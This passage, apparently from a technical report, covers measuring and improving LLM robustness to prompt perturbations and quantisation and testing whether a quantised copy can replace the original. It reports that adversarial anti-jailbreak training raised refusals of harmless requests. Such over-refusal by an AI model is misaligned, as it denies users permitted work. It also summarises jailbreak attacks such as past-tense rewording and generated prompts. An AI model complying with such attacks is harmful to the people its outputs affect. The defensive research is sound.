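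These results do not establish that Hunyuan is more robust in general. On Toolathlon, Hunyuan lost 48.1% of its clean score and Qwen lost 40.8%, and the ten models' robustness rankings on the two benchmarks were almost unrelated. The samples are also small. If each task is scored as pass or fail, a score of 64% on 25 tasks has a standard error of about 10 points, so the two models' true clean scores may differ. A lucky clean run would also exaggerate the measured drop.

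### A logistic model with four terms

A statistical model can separate how well a language model performs from how much a perturbation lowers that performance. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends logistic models for answers that are either right or wrong. These models use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a right answer to the chance of a wrong one. Log-odds are 0 when the chance of a right answer is 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%, and they increase without limit as it approaches 100%.

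A logistic model for robustness could be

log-odds of a right answer = θₘ − bᵢ − δₖ − γₘₖ

where m is the language model, i the item and k the perturbation. The last two terms are zero for the original prompt, and γ is always zero for the reference model.

| Term | Meaning | Results needed to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| θₘ | Ability of model m on original prompts | That model on many items |
| bᵢ | Difficulty of item i | Several models on that item |
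| δₖ | Loss that perturbation k causes in the reference | The reference on the same items with and without k |
| γₘₖ | Extra loss that k causes in model m | Both models on the same items with and without k |

The last term, the interaction, measures whether quantisation or fine-tuning has made the model more fragile. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty would not change any prediction, so the tester also has to fix a reference point, for example by setting the average difficulty to zero.

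Suppose the reference model has an ability of 1.2 and its 4-bit copy has an ability of 1.0. An item has a difficulty of 0.2, and typos lower the reference's log-odds by 0.5 and the copy's by 0.4 more than that. The tester converts log-odds x into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

| | Original prompt | With typos |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0, or 73% | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, or 62% |
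| 4-bit copy | 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, or 69% | 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.1, or 48% |

Without the interaction, the copy would have had a 57% chance with typos, so about 10 of the 21 points it loses to typos come from its extra fragility.

On an easy item with a difficulty of −3, the same typos lower the reference's chance only from 98.5% to 97.6%. A set of models with no interactions would therefore still give more stable answers on easy datasets, as in the IBM-led study. The regression cannot show whether this stability comes from competence or from a lack of room to change.

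In AgentPerturb, by contrast, Hunyuan and Qwen had equal clean scores on APEX-Agents but lost different amounts under perturbation, which suggests an interaction between model and perturbation. If the scores are treated as pass rates, perturbation lowered Hunyuan's log-odds of passing by 0.41 and Qwen's by 1.13, a difference of 0.72.

Multiple-choice tests need an adjustment because guessing alone gets some answers right. With four options, the tester can replace the probability formula with 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The weak model's fall from 28% to 26% then equals a loss of 1.1 in log-odds, about twice the middling model's 0.5. But a score of 28% on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about three points, so the weak model's real lead over guessing could be between almost nothing and nearly six points. Measuring its robustness would require easier questions.

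The answers are also not independent. If a language model answers 100 items in 24 wordings each, the 2,400 results come from only 100 items, and an analysis that ignores this will report margins of error that are too narrow. Luettgau and colleagues recommend multilevel models, which account for which answers share an item, a topic or a language model. They also use partial pooling, which pulls estimates based on little data towards their group's average. Repeats of identical prompts can form a further level. Brittlebench's variance split does part of this for one language model at a time, but it does not separate a perturbation's general effect from its extra effect on a particular language model.

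### Item response theory with few models

Without the two perturbation terms, the equation is the simplest form of item response theory, the method from educational testing that Choi and colleagues applied to judges. A common extension, the two-parameter model, multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty by the item's discrimination aᵢ:

log-odds of a right answer = aᵢ × (θₘ − bᵢ)

An item with high discrimination sharply separates strong models from weak ones. If an altered model loses 0.2 in ability, its log-odds fall by 0.4 on an item with a discrimination of 2, but by only 0.1 on an item with a discrimination of 0.5. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each of eight safety benchmarks, and statistical tests on all eight rejected the simpler model that gives every item the same discrimination.

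Estimating the extra parameters takes many test-takers, and language model tests usually have thousands of items but few models. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites a classical recommendation of at least 200 test-takers but used 15 models. The simple version worked, but the two-parameter version did not converge, and its ability estimates ran from −15.9 to 11.1, compared with a typical range of about −3 to 3. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) found across 18,000 simulated conditions that traditional fitting methods can become impractical on large benchmarks, while faster ones can give unreliable rankings and item estimates when the models are few or unevenly spread in ability.

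Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that querying the same model repeatedly reduces noise but does not add a new test-taker. The error in an item's estimated difficulty falls with the square root of the number of distinct models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. Quantised copies presumably add little as well, because they share most of their answers with the reference model.

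Scoring models by the probability they assign to the correct option, rather than only as right or wrong, provides more information per model. In simulations that started with 100 models scored right or wrong, adding 50 models scored by probability improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 scored right or wrong. This method assumes that the probability a model assigns to the correct option matches how often it would answer correctly, which may not hold for models that reason before answering.

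Estimates of item difficulty look very stable with enough models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) split 1,000 models at random into two halves, and the item difficulties estimated from each half correlated at 0.992. But the 1,000 models came from only 50 combinations of model family and size, so the two halves probably contained closely related models. The result is therefore weaker evidence that these difficulties would apply to a new model family.

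A tester comparing one reference with one copy doesn't need to estimate item difficulties. In the simple model, the chance of a drop on an item divided by the chance of a gain is e raised to the difference in ability, whatever the item's difficulty. The running example had 40 drops and 35 gains, so the estimated difference is ln(40/35) = 0.13. If the same 1,000 questions with typos produce 70 drops and 35 gains, the estimated difference is ln(70/35) = 0.69, and the interaction is 0.69 − 0.13 = 0.56.

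That seems large, but its 95% margin of error is about ±0.6 if the two sets of changes are independent, so 1,000 questions would not quite be enough to establish it. Because the estimate depends on four small counts, detecting extra fragility takes more questions than comparing accuracy.

### Predicting quantisation loss before testing

How well a quantised copy performs also depends on how its developer trained the original. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's loss from quantities such as its size. Loss here means the logarithm of perplexity, so a 0.10 increase in loss raises perplexity by about 10%.

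In November 2024, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 models with up to 1.7 billion weights on up to 26 billion tokens. For models quantised after training, they proposed

extra loss = C × (Dᵃ / Nᶜ) × e^(−P/g)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of weights, P the number of bits, and C, a, c and g are fitted constants. The exponents a and c were similar, so the loss depends mainly on the number of training tokens per weight. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more text packs more information into its weights, which makes rounding them more harmful. At some point, further training would then add more quantisation loss than it removes ordinary loss, and the quantised model would get worse.

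In the same month, *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reported a similar pattern in over 1,500 quantised versions of the Pythia models, which have 160 million to 12 billion weights. It fitted

extra loss = 0.017 × D^0.5251 / (N^0.2261 × P^5.4967)

| Weights | Training tokens | Bits | Predicted extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1 trillion | 4 | 0.10 |
| 7 billion | 1 trillion | 3 | 0.48 |
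| 70 billion | 1 trillion | 4 | 0.06 |
| 7 billion | 10 trillion | 4 | 0.33 |

Going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies the loss by almost five. Training on ten times as many tokens multiplies it by 3.4, while making the model ten times larger reduces it by about 40%. The paper used the law to warn that low-bit quantisation might work badly on future models trained on 100 trillion tokens. But the law was fitted to models trained on at most 206 billion tokens, so even the last row of the table extrapolates about fiftyfold. The paper fitted new constants for Llama and Qwen models, so the numbers for Pythia do not apply to other families.

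Quantisation-aware training seems much less sensitive to the amount of data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training*, ran 268 experiments, mostly on models with fewer than 600 million weights. With 4-bit weights and activations, training on ten times as many tokens raised the extra loss from quantisation by an average of 22%. The error from rounding weights grew by 43%, and the error from rounding activations grew by 12%.

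### The reply about training dynamics

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping argued in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (October 2025) that the 2024 studies had confused the effect of the amount of data with that of the learning rate. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training. Later checkpoints (saved versions) from a single run, such as those in the Pythia study, have therefore been trained on more tokens and saved at a lower learning rate, and either difference could make them harder to quantise.

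The two can be separated in some newer models, because their developers kept the learning rate constant for most of the run. The 4-bit error of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights trained on 11 trillion tokens, hardly changed over trillions of tokens at a constant rate, then rose sharply when the rate fell.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also trained a model with 160 million weights and lowered the learning rate after different amounts of data, from about 10 billion to 100 billion tokens. The final quantisation errors were similar. When they used the earlier work's gradually falling learning rate, the error grew with the amount of data, as Kumar and colleagues had found. When they kept the rate constant and lowered it only at the end, the error stayed stable for the 160-million-weight model and grew more slowly for a 70-million-weight model.

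Higher learning rates gave lower quantisation error at similar loss, and so did averaging the weights of several checkpoints. A possible reason is that a lower rate lets training settle into a narrow valley, where a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that the loss curved more sharply at lower rates, but they present this explanation as a hypothesis.

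The reply is convincing on its main point, that the number of training tokens alone cannot predict quantisation loss, but it does not rule out an effect of training length. The error also rose slightly while the learning rate was constant, some growth remained in the smaller model, and the controlled runs were very small by current standards. Model size still seems to help, perhaps because rounding errors grow less from layer to layer in larger models, as *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) found.

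These laws mainly help testers decide which copies to test first. They predict average loss on ordinary text, so they cannot estimate how quantisation and typos interact.

### Models that no single score can rank

Even with a good statistical model, one language model may perform better on clean prompts and another on perturbed ones. A language model is dominated if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of language models that no other model dominates.

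Only DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol are on the Pareto front for clean and perturbed scores on APEX-Agents. GPT-5.6-Sol beats the remaining eight models on both scores, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash is on the front because its clean score is 2.5 points higher than GPT-5.6-Sol's.

Choosing between them requires an estimate of how often the agent will meet faulty information. If w is the share of tasks that resemble the perturbed ones, the expected scores are 88.0 − 41.0w for Flash and 85.5 − 4.9w for GPT-5.6-Sol. The scores are equal when w is about 7%, so Flash is the better choice only if w is lower than that.

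Which models are on the front depends on the measures the tester picks. If relative drop replaces the perturbed score, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3 join the front. Kimi-K3 joins because its score of 40 falls by only 2.5%, even though GPT-5.6-Sol scores twice as high on the perturbed tasks. The perturbed score is therefore a better second measure than relative drop.

Small samples also make the front uncertain. Flash leads by 2.5 points, which is less than one task out of 25. To estimate the uncertainty, the tester can draw 25 tasks at random from the original 25, allowing repeats, recalculate the front, and repeat this a thousand times. If a model appears on the front in only half of the draws, the evidence that it belongs there is weak.

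Token use can be a third measure, and it may change under perturbation even when the model succeeds. In AgentPerturb, Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73% more tokens on average when the information was faulty. The median hardly changed, so a few very long runs caused most of the increase. Each added measure tends to put more models on the Pareto front, so the tester should include only measures that would affect the choice of model.

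## Training for robustness and task performance at once

Most methods of training for robustness add a second term to the ordinary training loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty for changed outputs

The task loss measures how wrong the outputs are, and the penalty measures how much they change under perturbation. The developer chooses λ, the weight on the penalty. When λ is zero, this is ordinary fine-tuning. Raising λ favours more stable outputs, even if they contain more errors. A model that gives every prompt the same answer has a penalty of zero, so with a large enough λ its total loss is lower than that of any useful model.

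Suppose a model sorts insurance claims into four equally common categories with a task loss of 0.40 and a penalty of 0.05. A model that ignores the claim and gives each category a 25% probability has a task loss of ln 4, or 1.39, and no penalty. If the total loss is the task loss plus λ times the penalty, this useless model has the lower total once λ exceeds about 20.

In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) varied this weight for Qwen3-0.6B. They scored answers by word overlap on task types not in the training data.

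| λ | Average over wordings | Best wording | Worst wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.509 | 0.639 | 0.349 |
| 1 | 0.509 | 0.639 | 0.359 |
| 10 | 0.495 | 0.631 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.353 | 0.452 | 0.110 |

With penalty weights up to 10, the score for the worst wording rose slightly and the average score fell slightly. At a weight of 100, all the scores fell sharply and varied more across wordings, with the gap between the best and worst widening from 0.26 to 0.34.

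### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a perturbed prompt as it would to the clean one. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), the model first answers every clean prompt and is then trained to give the same answers to the perturbed versions. Because the targets are the model's own answers from before this training, it can no longer satisfy the penalty by giving every prompt the same answer. However, it also learns from any wrong answers among the targets. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the idea to the model's internal activity, such as how it distributes attention.

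A simpler alternative is to train on several wordings of each task without a penalty. Sadrieh and Štefánik compared the approaches on four models, using 48 datasets for training and 11 for testing. Training on several wordings, with only one wording in each batch, raised Llama-3.2-1B's score on the worst wording from 0.210 to 0.363. Training for five times as long on a single wording raised it only to 0.242, so the extra training steps explain little of the gain. The benefit did not extend to every model, and shuffling all the wordings together lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on the worst wording from 0.519 to 0.458.

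Adding a consistency penalty rarely improved on this. On new examples of the training tasks, the penalty made both Llama models' predictions more similar across wordings than any other method did. On new tasks, however, Llama-3.2-1B trained with the penalty had the least similar predictions of all its versions trained on several wordings. With every method, the gap between the best and worst wordings remained at 40% to 57% of performance, on tasks that mostly had short answers. Sadrieh and Štefánik tuned the penalty's weight only on the two smallest models, so better tuning might narrow the gap for larger ones.

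### A penalty for each segment

In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (May 2026), Li and colleagues use their segment-by-segment comparison of outputs as a penalty when training a LoRA adapter.

1. Represent each segment by the average of the model's internal activations over its tokens.
2. Match the segments from the clean and perturbed versions so that the total distance between matched segments is as small as possible. The matching method, optimal transport, can divide one segment among several, so it tolerates changes in order or length.
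3. Calculate the drift dᵤ of each of the U segments, and add the average drift to a smoothed maximum:

(1/U) × Σ dᵤ + (1/β) × ln Σ exp(β × dᵤ)

4. Add a penalty on the size of the adapter's two matrices in the layers that control attention, because a large adapter can amplify a disturbance in the input.

If nine segments drift by 0.02 and one by 0.50, the average is 0.068. With β set to 20, the second term is 0.50, so training concentrates on the segment that changed most. However, both versions process the same reference summary during training, so the penalty compares the model's internal representations of identical sentences. It does not directly penalise a false claim that appears only when the model generates its own summary.

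Li and colleagues tested the method on summarising articles altered with typos, deleted words, synonyms and paraphrases. The table compares it with SMART, an earlier consistency method. Lower figures are better in every column.

| Model and articles | Change in word-overlap score, SMART | Same, segment method | Change in meaning, SMART | Same, segment method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base, CNN/DailyMail | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.18 | 0.20 |
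| BART-base, XSum | 1.3% | 1.9% | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| T5-base, PubMed (overlap without paraphrases) | 2.8% | 24.1% | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Mistral-7B, PubMed | 12.4% | 7.5% | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The results are mixed. With Mistral-7B, the only large model, word overlap held up better, but the meaning of the summaries changed more, when the method is meant to make it change less. The paper reports an 81% improvement in word overlap on CNN/DailyMail, but the three results behind that figure give about 60%. They would give 81% if two of the three changes were small rises that cancelled part of a fall.

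Li and colleagues call their method's performance on clean inputs competitive but publish no scores for it. The method's effect on clean performance is therefore unknown, and poor summaries could explain some of the stability. They tested for overfitting by training on one dataset and testing on another. When BART-base was trained on news and tested on medical articles, a combined measure of output change was 0.19 with their method and 0.33 with SMART. This is encouraging, but the test used the same kinds of perturbation as before.

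### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces ready-made perturbations with a search. For each input x, an inner search finds the change δ that raises the loss most, and an outer update then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the changed input:

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over δ of loss(x + δ; θ) ]

Searching through real tokens at every training step would be slow. Developers often alter the tokens' embeddings instead, because gradients can adjust these smoothly.

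In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) used this method to train models to refuse harmful requests. The inner search makes a harmful answer more likely, and the outer update makes that answer less likely and a refusal more likely. A KL penalty keeps the model's responses to ordinary conversations close to the original model's. Without that penalty, a model could minimise the loss by answering every prompt with a refusal.

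They argue that earlier methods fail because their fixed sets of harmful prompts cover too few of the ways a request can be worded. A model may resist an elaborate attack but comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense. They therefore used a diffusion language model to write 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, since such a model can fill in a prompt to fit a given answer. They kept the 16 most effective and ran the inner search on each.

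| Model and training | Harmful behaviours produced by at least one attack | Compliance with harmless requests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 100% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| Standard adversarial training | 88% | 46.4% | 63.7% |
| With generated prompts | 36% | 46.4% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100% | 74.8% | 78.9% |
| Standard adversarial training | 93% | 54.4% | 78.7% |
| With generated prompts | 18% | 46.4% | 77.3% |

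The harmless requests come from XSTest, a set designed to detect needless refusals. Compliance fell by 20 points for Llama and 28 for Qwen, while MMLU scores hardly changed, so a tester who checked only general knowledge would miss most of the decline in performance.

Hu and colleagues also varied the KL weight and the number of search steps on Llama to measure the trade-off between robustness and compliance with harmless requests. Their method beat the earlier ones at every setting. But when the model complied about as often as the original, it was only about as robust as with earlier adversarial training, which had blocked just 6% to 23% of attacks that used diffusion-generated prompts. Most of the extra protection therefore came with more refusals of harmless requests.

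Their comparisons also show that a defence can overfit to one kind of attack. Standard adversarial training blocked every attack that tried many random variations of a prompt, but 88% of the diffusion attacks succeeded. After training on diffusion prompts without the inner search, 88% of the random-variation attacks and 23% of the diffusion attacks succeeded. Combining the two training methods gave success rates of 0% for random variations and 32% for diffusion attacks.

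### Simulating rounding during training

In quantisation-aware training, the perturbation is the rounding of the weights. The software keeps a full-precision copy of every weight and repeats these steps:

1. Round the weights, run the model with the rounded values and calculate the loss.
2. Calculate how each weight should change. Rounding makes the true gradient zero almost everywhere, so the software treats the rounding step as if it had a slope of 1.
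3. Apply the changes to the full-precision copy.

Small updates to the full-precision copy of a weight can build up until they cross a rounding boundary. With a rounding step of 0.1, for example, four updates of 0.01 take the copy from 0.12 to 0.16, and the network then computes with 0.2 instead of 0.1. When training ends, the software keeps only the rounded weights.

This training can be slow and unstable. In *Quantization-Aware Healing*, Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) used it on 4-bit models that had also had many of their weights removed. Quality improved slowly and collapsed after its peak. When they instead trained the compressed model to imitate the original, it reached a similar peak about seven times faster and stayed stable. The researchers all work for Multiverse Computing, and the result comes from the company's own pipeline.

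*Beyond 4 bits* (2026) describes 4-bit weights as causing almost no loss in performance with the best rounding methods, so the extra training is most useful at lower precision. Even with that training, 2-bit models still perform much worse than 4-bit ones.

Simulating rounding during training may also make a model less sensitive to later changes in its stored weights. Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, changed one stored value at a time in toy models. On average, 86% of the changes left predictions almost the same after quantisation-aware training, compared with 3% when the models were rounded only after training. Results from toy models are weak evidence about models with billions of weights.

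### Repairing a model after quantisation

Quantising first and then training only on what the model has lost may take less data and compute. In *InfiJanice*, Li, Su and colleagues (2025) repaired the mathematical reasoning of 4-bit models with as few as 332 examples and three to five minutes of training on one graphics card.

They collected problems that the 16-bit model solved and the 4-bit copy did not. A panel of five language models identified the first wrong step in each failed solution, and people settled the disagreements. A larger model then continued the solution from that point to the correct answer. They trained a small adapter with direct preference optimisation, which makes the corrected solution more probable relative to the failed one. On two 3-billion-weight models, restarting from the first wrong step gave an average score 5.6 points higher than using the 16-bit model's complete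 solutions.

The table shows five of the seven models, quantised with GPTQ. Each cell gives the 16-bit score, then the 4-bit score before and after repair.

| Model | Competition mathematics | School mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.4; 26.4 → 33.0 | 71.3; 69.7 → 73.0 | 61.8; 59.5 → 59.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.4; 33.6 → 36.0 | 76.9; 76.3 → 79.7 | 68.6; 66.4 → 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 16.6; 8.6 → 8.4 | 43.0; 25.0 → 25.9 | 45.5; 42.9 → 44.2 |
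| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.0; 31.2 → 40.6 | 76.0; 68.5 → 75.2 | 65.1; 62.1 → 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6; 41.6 → 46.0 | 75.5; 81.1 → 76.9 | 73.3; 71.5 → 72.6 |

Across all seven models and both GPTQ and AWQ, the repair raised the average score on competition mathematics from 25.4% to 29.6%, about the same as the 16-bit average of 29.5%. It did not restore the smallest model. The benefit carried over only partly to other tasks. School mathematics scores rose in nine of the 14 quantised copies and fell in five. MMLU scores rose in all 14, but by less than two points, and never reached the 16-bit score. The tests did not cover programming or tool use.

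Some of the gain probably comes from the model learning new skills rather than recovering those lost to quantisation. Quantisation had not lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on competition mathematics, yet the score rose by 4.4 points after training. Training the 16-bit model on the same 332 examples would separate the two effects. The 16-bit baseline is also low because the model had first been trained to write its solutions in numbered steps. Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.5% on school mathematics as the baseline, but 87.0% in the paper's initial comparison of quantisation methods.

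### Measures that need no training

An operator can use more bits in the parts of a model where rounding does the most harm. Eamaz and Soltanalian chose a bit width for each layer of 12 four-layer toy models by checking how often small disturbances left the predictions unchanged. The resulting models disagreed with the full-precision ones on 39.6% of predictions, compared with 45.6% when the bit widths were chosen only by rounding error in the weights. The advantage was almost the same on a second text not used to choose the bit widths.

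In GPT-2, a larger but old model, 84.4% of predictions made with 4-bit keys and values in the attention cache matched those made with a 16-bit cache. Using 8 bits for the keys raised this to 95.8% and took 44% more cache memory. Using the same extra memory for the values instead raised it only to 85.1%.

**Correcting the prompt first.** In *Robustness of Prompting*, Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025) had the model correct a noisy question, then answer it using an automatically written instruction. On six arithmetic datasets, GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 84.3% on clean questions. Scrambled letters lowered this to 77.5%, and the method raised it back to 82.2%. When the questions contained irrelevant details, the method raised accuracy from 58.9% to 74.0%. On one of the datasets, the method used 1.7 to 3 times as many tokens as asking directly, and the average gains for GPT-4o and two small reasoning models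 were only 1.3 to 3.8 points.

Correction can also remove useful parts of a prompt. On common-sense questions with irrelevant details, the method lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 74.8% to 70.8%. An ordinary spell-checker helped in five of six tests but made one set of arithmetic questions harder to answer. Mu and colleagues wrote a separate correction instruction for each type of error, which a deployed system could not do without knowing the error in advance. They also did not test the method on clean prompts.

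**Combining several answers.** The operator can ask a question in several wordings and take the majority answer. If each of three answers has an independent 80% chance of being right, the majority is right 90% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 35% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy on hard questions. Answers from one model also tend to share errors, which reduces the gain. Free-text answers have no simple majority, but a language model can pick the best of several, as in the Ask-to-Choose method from *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025).

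All these measures can overfit to the perturbations or texts that the developer used to design them, and each needs a different check.

| Measure | Main cost | Result that would reveal overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency training | A training run, and possibly lower clean scores | Outputs agree on the training tasks but not on new tasks or new kinds of perturbation |
| Segment-level training | The same, plus matching segments at every step | Drift falls on reference summaries, but freely written ones still contain reversed claims |
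| Adversarial training | A search at every step, and more needless refusals | A kind of attack absent from training still succeeds |
| Quantisation-aware training | A long training run | Scores recover on text like the training data but not in other subjects or languages |
| Repair with failed examples | Minutes of training, plus larger models to find and correct errors | Mathematics improves while programming or instruction-following gets worse |
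| Higher precision for some parts | More memory | A different text gives a different choice of sensitive parts |
| Prompt correction | Up to three times the tokens | Clean prompts or unfamiliar errors come back with a changed meaning |
| Combined answers | One run for each wording | The gain disappears with wordings that the developer did not use to design the vote |

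## Deciding whether the altered model may replace the original

In the running example, the reference model answered 70.0% of 1,000 questions correctly and the quantised copy 69.5%. The operator needs to know whether the true loss in accuracy could be large enough to matter, which a test for a significant difference cannot determine.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

McNemar's test, published in 1947, depends only on the numbers of drops and gains:

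chi-squared = (drops − gains)² / (drops + gains) = (40 − 35)² / 75 = 0.33

The usual threshold for significance is 3.84. If drops and gains were equally likely, an imbalance at least as large as the one observed would occur 56% of the time, so the difference is not statistically significant.

A small test can miss a serious loss. With 6 drops and 2 gains on 100 questions, chi-squared is only 2.0, although the copy has lost four percentage points. A confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of losses that fit the data.

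1. Score each question −1 for a drop, +1 for a gain and 0 otherwise. The mean is −5/1,000, or −0.5 points.
2. The variance is the mean of the squared scores minus the square of the mean: 0.075 − 0.005² = 0.074975.
3. The standard error is √(0.074975/1,000), or 0.87 points.
4. The 95% interval is −0.5 ± 1.96 × 0.87, or about −2.2 to +1.2 points.

The copy could therefore be two points worse than the reference or one point better. Treating the two accuracies as independent would widen the margin from ±1.7 to ±4.0 points. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) warn in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that this mistake can hide real damage.

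### Testing for non-inferiority

A non-inferiority test assumes that the copy is unacceptably worse than the original unless the data rule that out. The operator sets the margin, which is the largest acceptable loss, before seeing the result, because choosing it afterwards could let them decide whether the copy passes. The copy passes if the one-sided 95% upper limit on its loss is below the margin. Here the limit is 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.87 = 1.9 points, so the copy fails with a one-point margin and passes with a two-point margin.

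Failing means only that 1,000 questions were too few to rule out the copy being more than a point worse. With many more questions, a loss can be statistically significant and still acceptable. Kübler and colleagues tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 25,282 questions, and their standard errors give the limits in the last column.

| Version | Answer flips | Change in accuracy | Significant loss? | Upper limit on loss |
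|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating point (FP8) | 8.7% | +0.04 points | No | 0.3 points |
| 8-bit attention and cache | 9.0% | −0.79 points | Yes | 1.1 points |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | −1.73 points | Yes | 2.1 points |

An operator with a margin of 1.5 points could accept the first two versions. Their flip rates are almost the same, so a limit on flips could not have shown which of them had a detectable loss.

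### How many questions the test needs

Suppose the altered model is really as accurate as the original, 7.5% of answers flip, and the operator wants an 80% chance of ruling out a one-point loss in accuracy.

1. The standard error of the measured difference is √(0.075/N).
2. The copy passes if its measured loss plus 1.645 standard errors is below one point.
3. In 80% of tests, chance makes the measured loss no more than 0.842 standard errors. One point must therefore cover 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors, so the standard error can be at most 0.402 points.
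4. N = 0.075 / 0.00402², or about 4,600 questions.

The general formula for a one-sided 5% test with 80% power is

N = 6.18 × answer flip rate / margin²

Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions the operator needs, to about 18,500. The number also quadruples if the margin stays at one point but the copy is truly half a point worse than the original, because that leaves only half a point between the copy and the margin.

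Adding 3,600 questions to the original 1,000 and testing again would give the copy a second chance to pass by luck. Suppose the operator instead runs 4,600 new questions and finds 178 drops and 167 gains. The measured loss is 0.24 points and its upper limit is 0.90, below the one-point margin, so the copy passes. McNemar's chi-squared is 0.35, almost the same as before, although the evidence is now much stronger.

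Questions that never flip take compute to run but give no information about the difference between the models. Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times on MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 0.3 and removed the questions that it always got right or always got wrong. This cut the benchmark by almost half and kept 86% to 89% of the flips in two quantised versions. The shorter set is useful for comparing many candidates, but it leaves out some flips, including questions that the original reliably answered correctly and the copy got wrong. The final test should therefore use the full set, which also keeps the margin in its original units.

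### Statistically lossless quantisation

Running thousands of questions on every candidate takes a lot of compute, so a quick first screen is useful. In May 2026, Helcig and colleagues set thresholds for their two standards. A task-lossless copy keeps at least 99% of the original's average benchmark score. A distribution-lossless copy has an expected acceptance rate, defined as one minus the total variation, of at least 0.99, which means that its next-token probabilities overlap with the original's by at least 99% on average.

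One study measured how accuracy changes with KL divergence from the original model by adding increasing amounts of random noise to the weights of six models and testing them on reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, programming and retrieval. Every model kept its original accuracy while KL stayed below about 0.01. Above that level, mathematics and programming were more sensitive than retrieval. The threshold may not apply to other methods or texts, because the noise only approximates rounding error and the study calculated KL over the original model's ten most probable tokens.

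They also propose a way to find a threshold for each model from one benchmark measurement. For small changes, accuracy falls roughly in a straight line:

share of score kept = 1 − α × KL

The tester measures the KL divergence and benchmark score of one moderately damaged copy, then divides the fraction of the score lost by the KL to get the slope α. For example, a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B had a KL of 0.0172 and kept 97.94% of the original's score, so α is 0.0206/0.0172, or about 1.2. Keeping 99% of the score therefore requires a KL below 0.01/1.2, or about 0.008.

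The slope is unreliable if the copy has lost very little of the score. One 4-bit copy of Llama-3.3-70B kept 99.9% of the score at a KL of 0.0244, and the formula gives a threshold of 0.24 from it. Another kept 99.5% at a KL of 0.0150, which gives a threshold of 0.03. Helcig and colleagues therefore recommend using a copy with a clear loss, though they advise against 3-bit copies because the relationship may no longer be linear.

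These thresholds can rule out badly damaged versions, but they cannot rank the ones that pass. With a slope of 1.2, KLs of 0.002 and 0.006 predict scores that differ by about 0.5%, which is less than the original's own variation of about 1% between runs. For Qwen3-8B, the distribution-lossless copy scored 99.3% of the original's average, while the smaller copy, which met only the task-lossless standard, scored 100.3%.

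### Separate limits for averages, groups and fixed behaviours

In tests by Helcig and colleagues, a uniform 4-bit copy of Qwen3-8B kept 97.6% of the original's average score, but its score on MMLU with written reasoning fell from 71.2% to 60.0%. No other benchmark score fell by more than 1.7 points. The operator therefore needs limits on individual benchmark scores as well as on the average.

| What the limit covers | Example of a limit | Approximate test size |
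|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Loss below 1 point | 4,600 questions |
| Worst task group | Loss below 3 points in every group | 520 questions per group |
| Behaviour that must not change | No newly answered harmful request | 3,000 requests that the reference refuses |

The sample sizes for accuracy assume a flip rate of 7.5% and no true loss. For refusals, the tester counts only harmful requests that the original refused and the copy answers, because refusing one more harmful request does not make up for answering another. If none of 3,000 representative requests produces a new harmful answer, the true rate is probably below 0.1%. Even a copy with a true rate of 0.01% would produce at least one such answer, and so fail, about a quarter of the time.

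Requiring a copy to pass every group's test does not increase the risk of accepting a bad one. A copy whose loss exceeds the limit in one group has at most a 5% chance of passing that group's test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all. But the requirement does increase the risk of rejecting a good copy. With five independent groups and 80% power in each, a copy with no true loss passes all five tests only 33% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 940 questions per group.

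A tester who checks for damage on many tasks must also allow for false alarms. Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine the tasks into one test.

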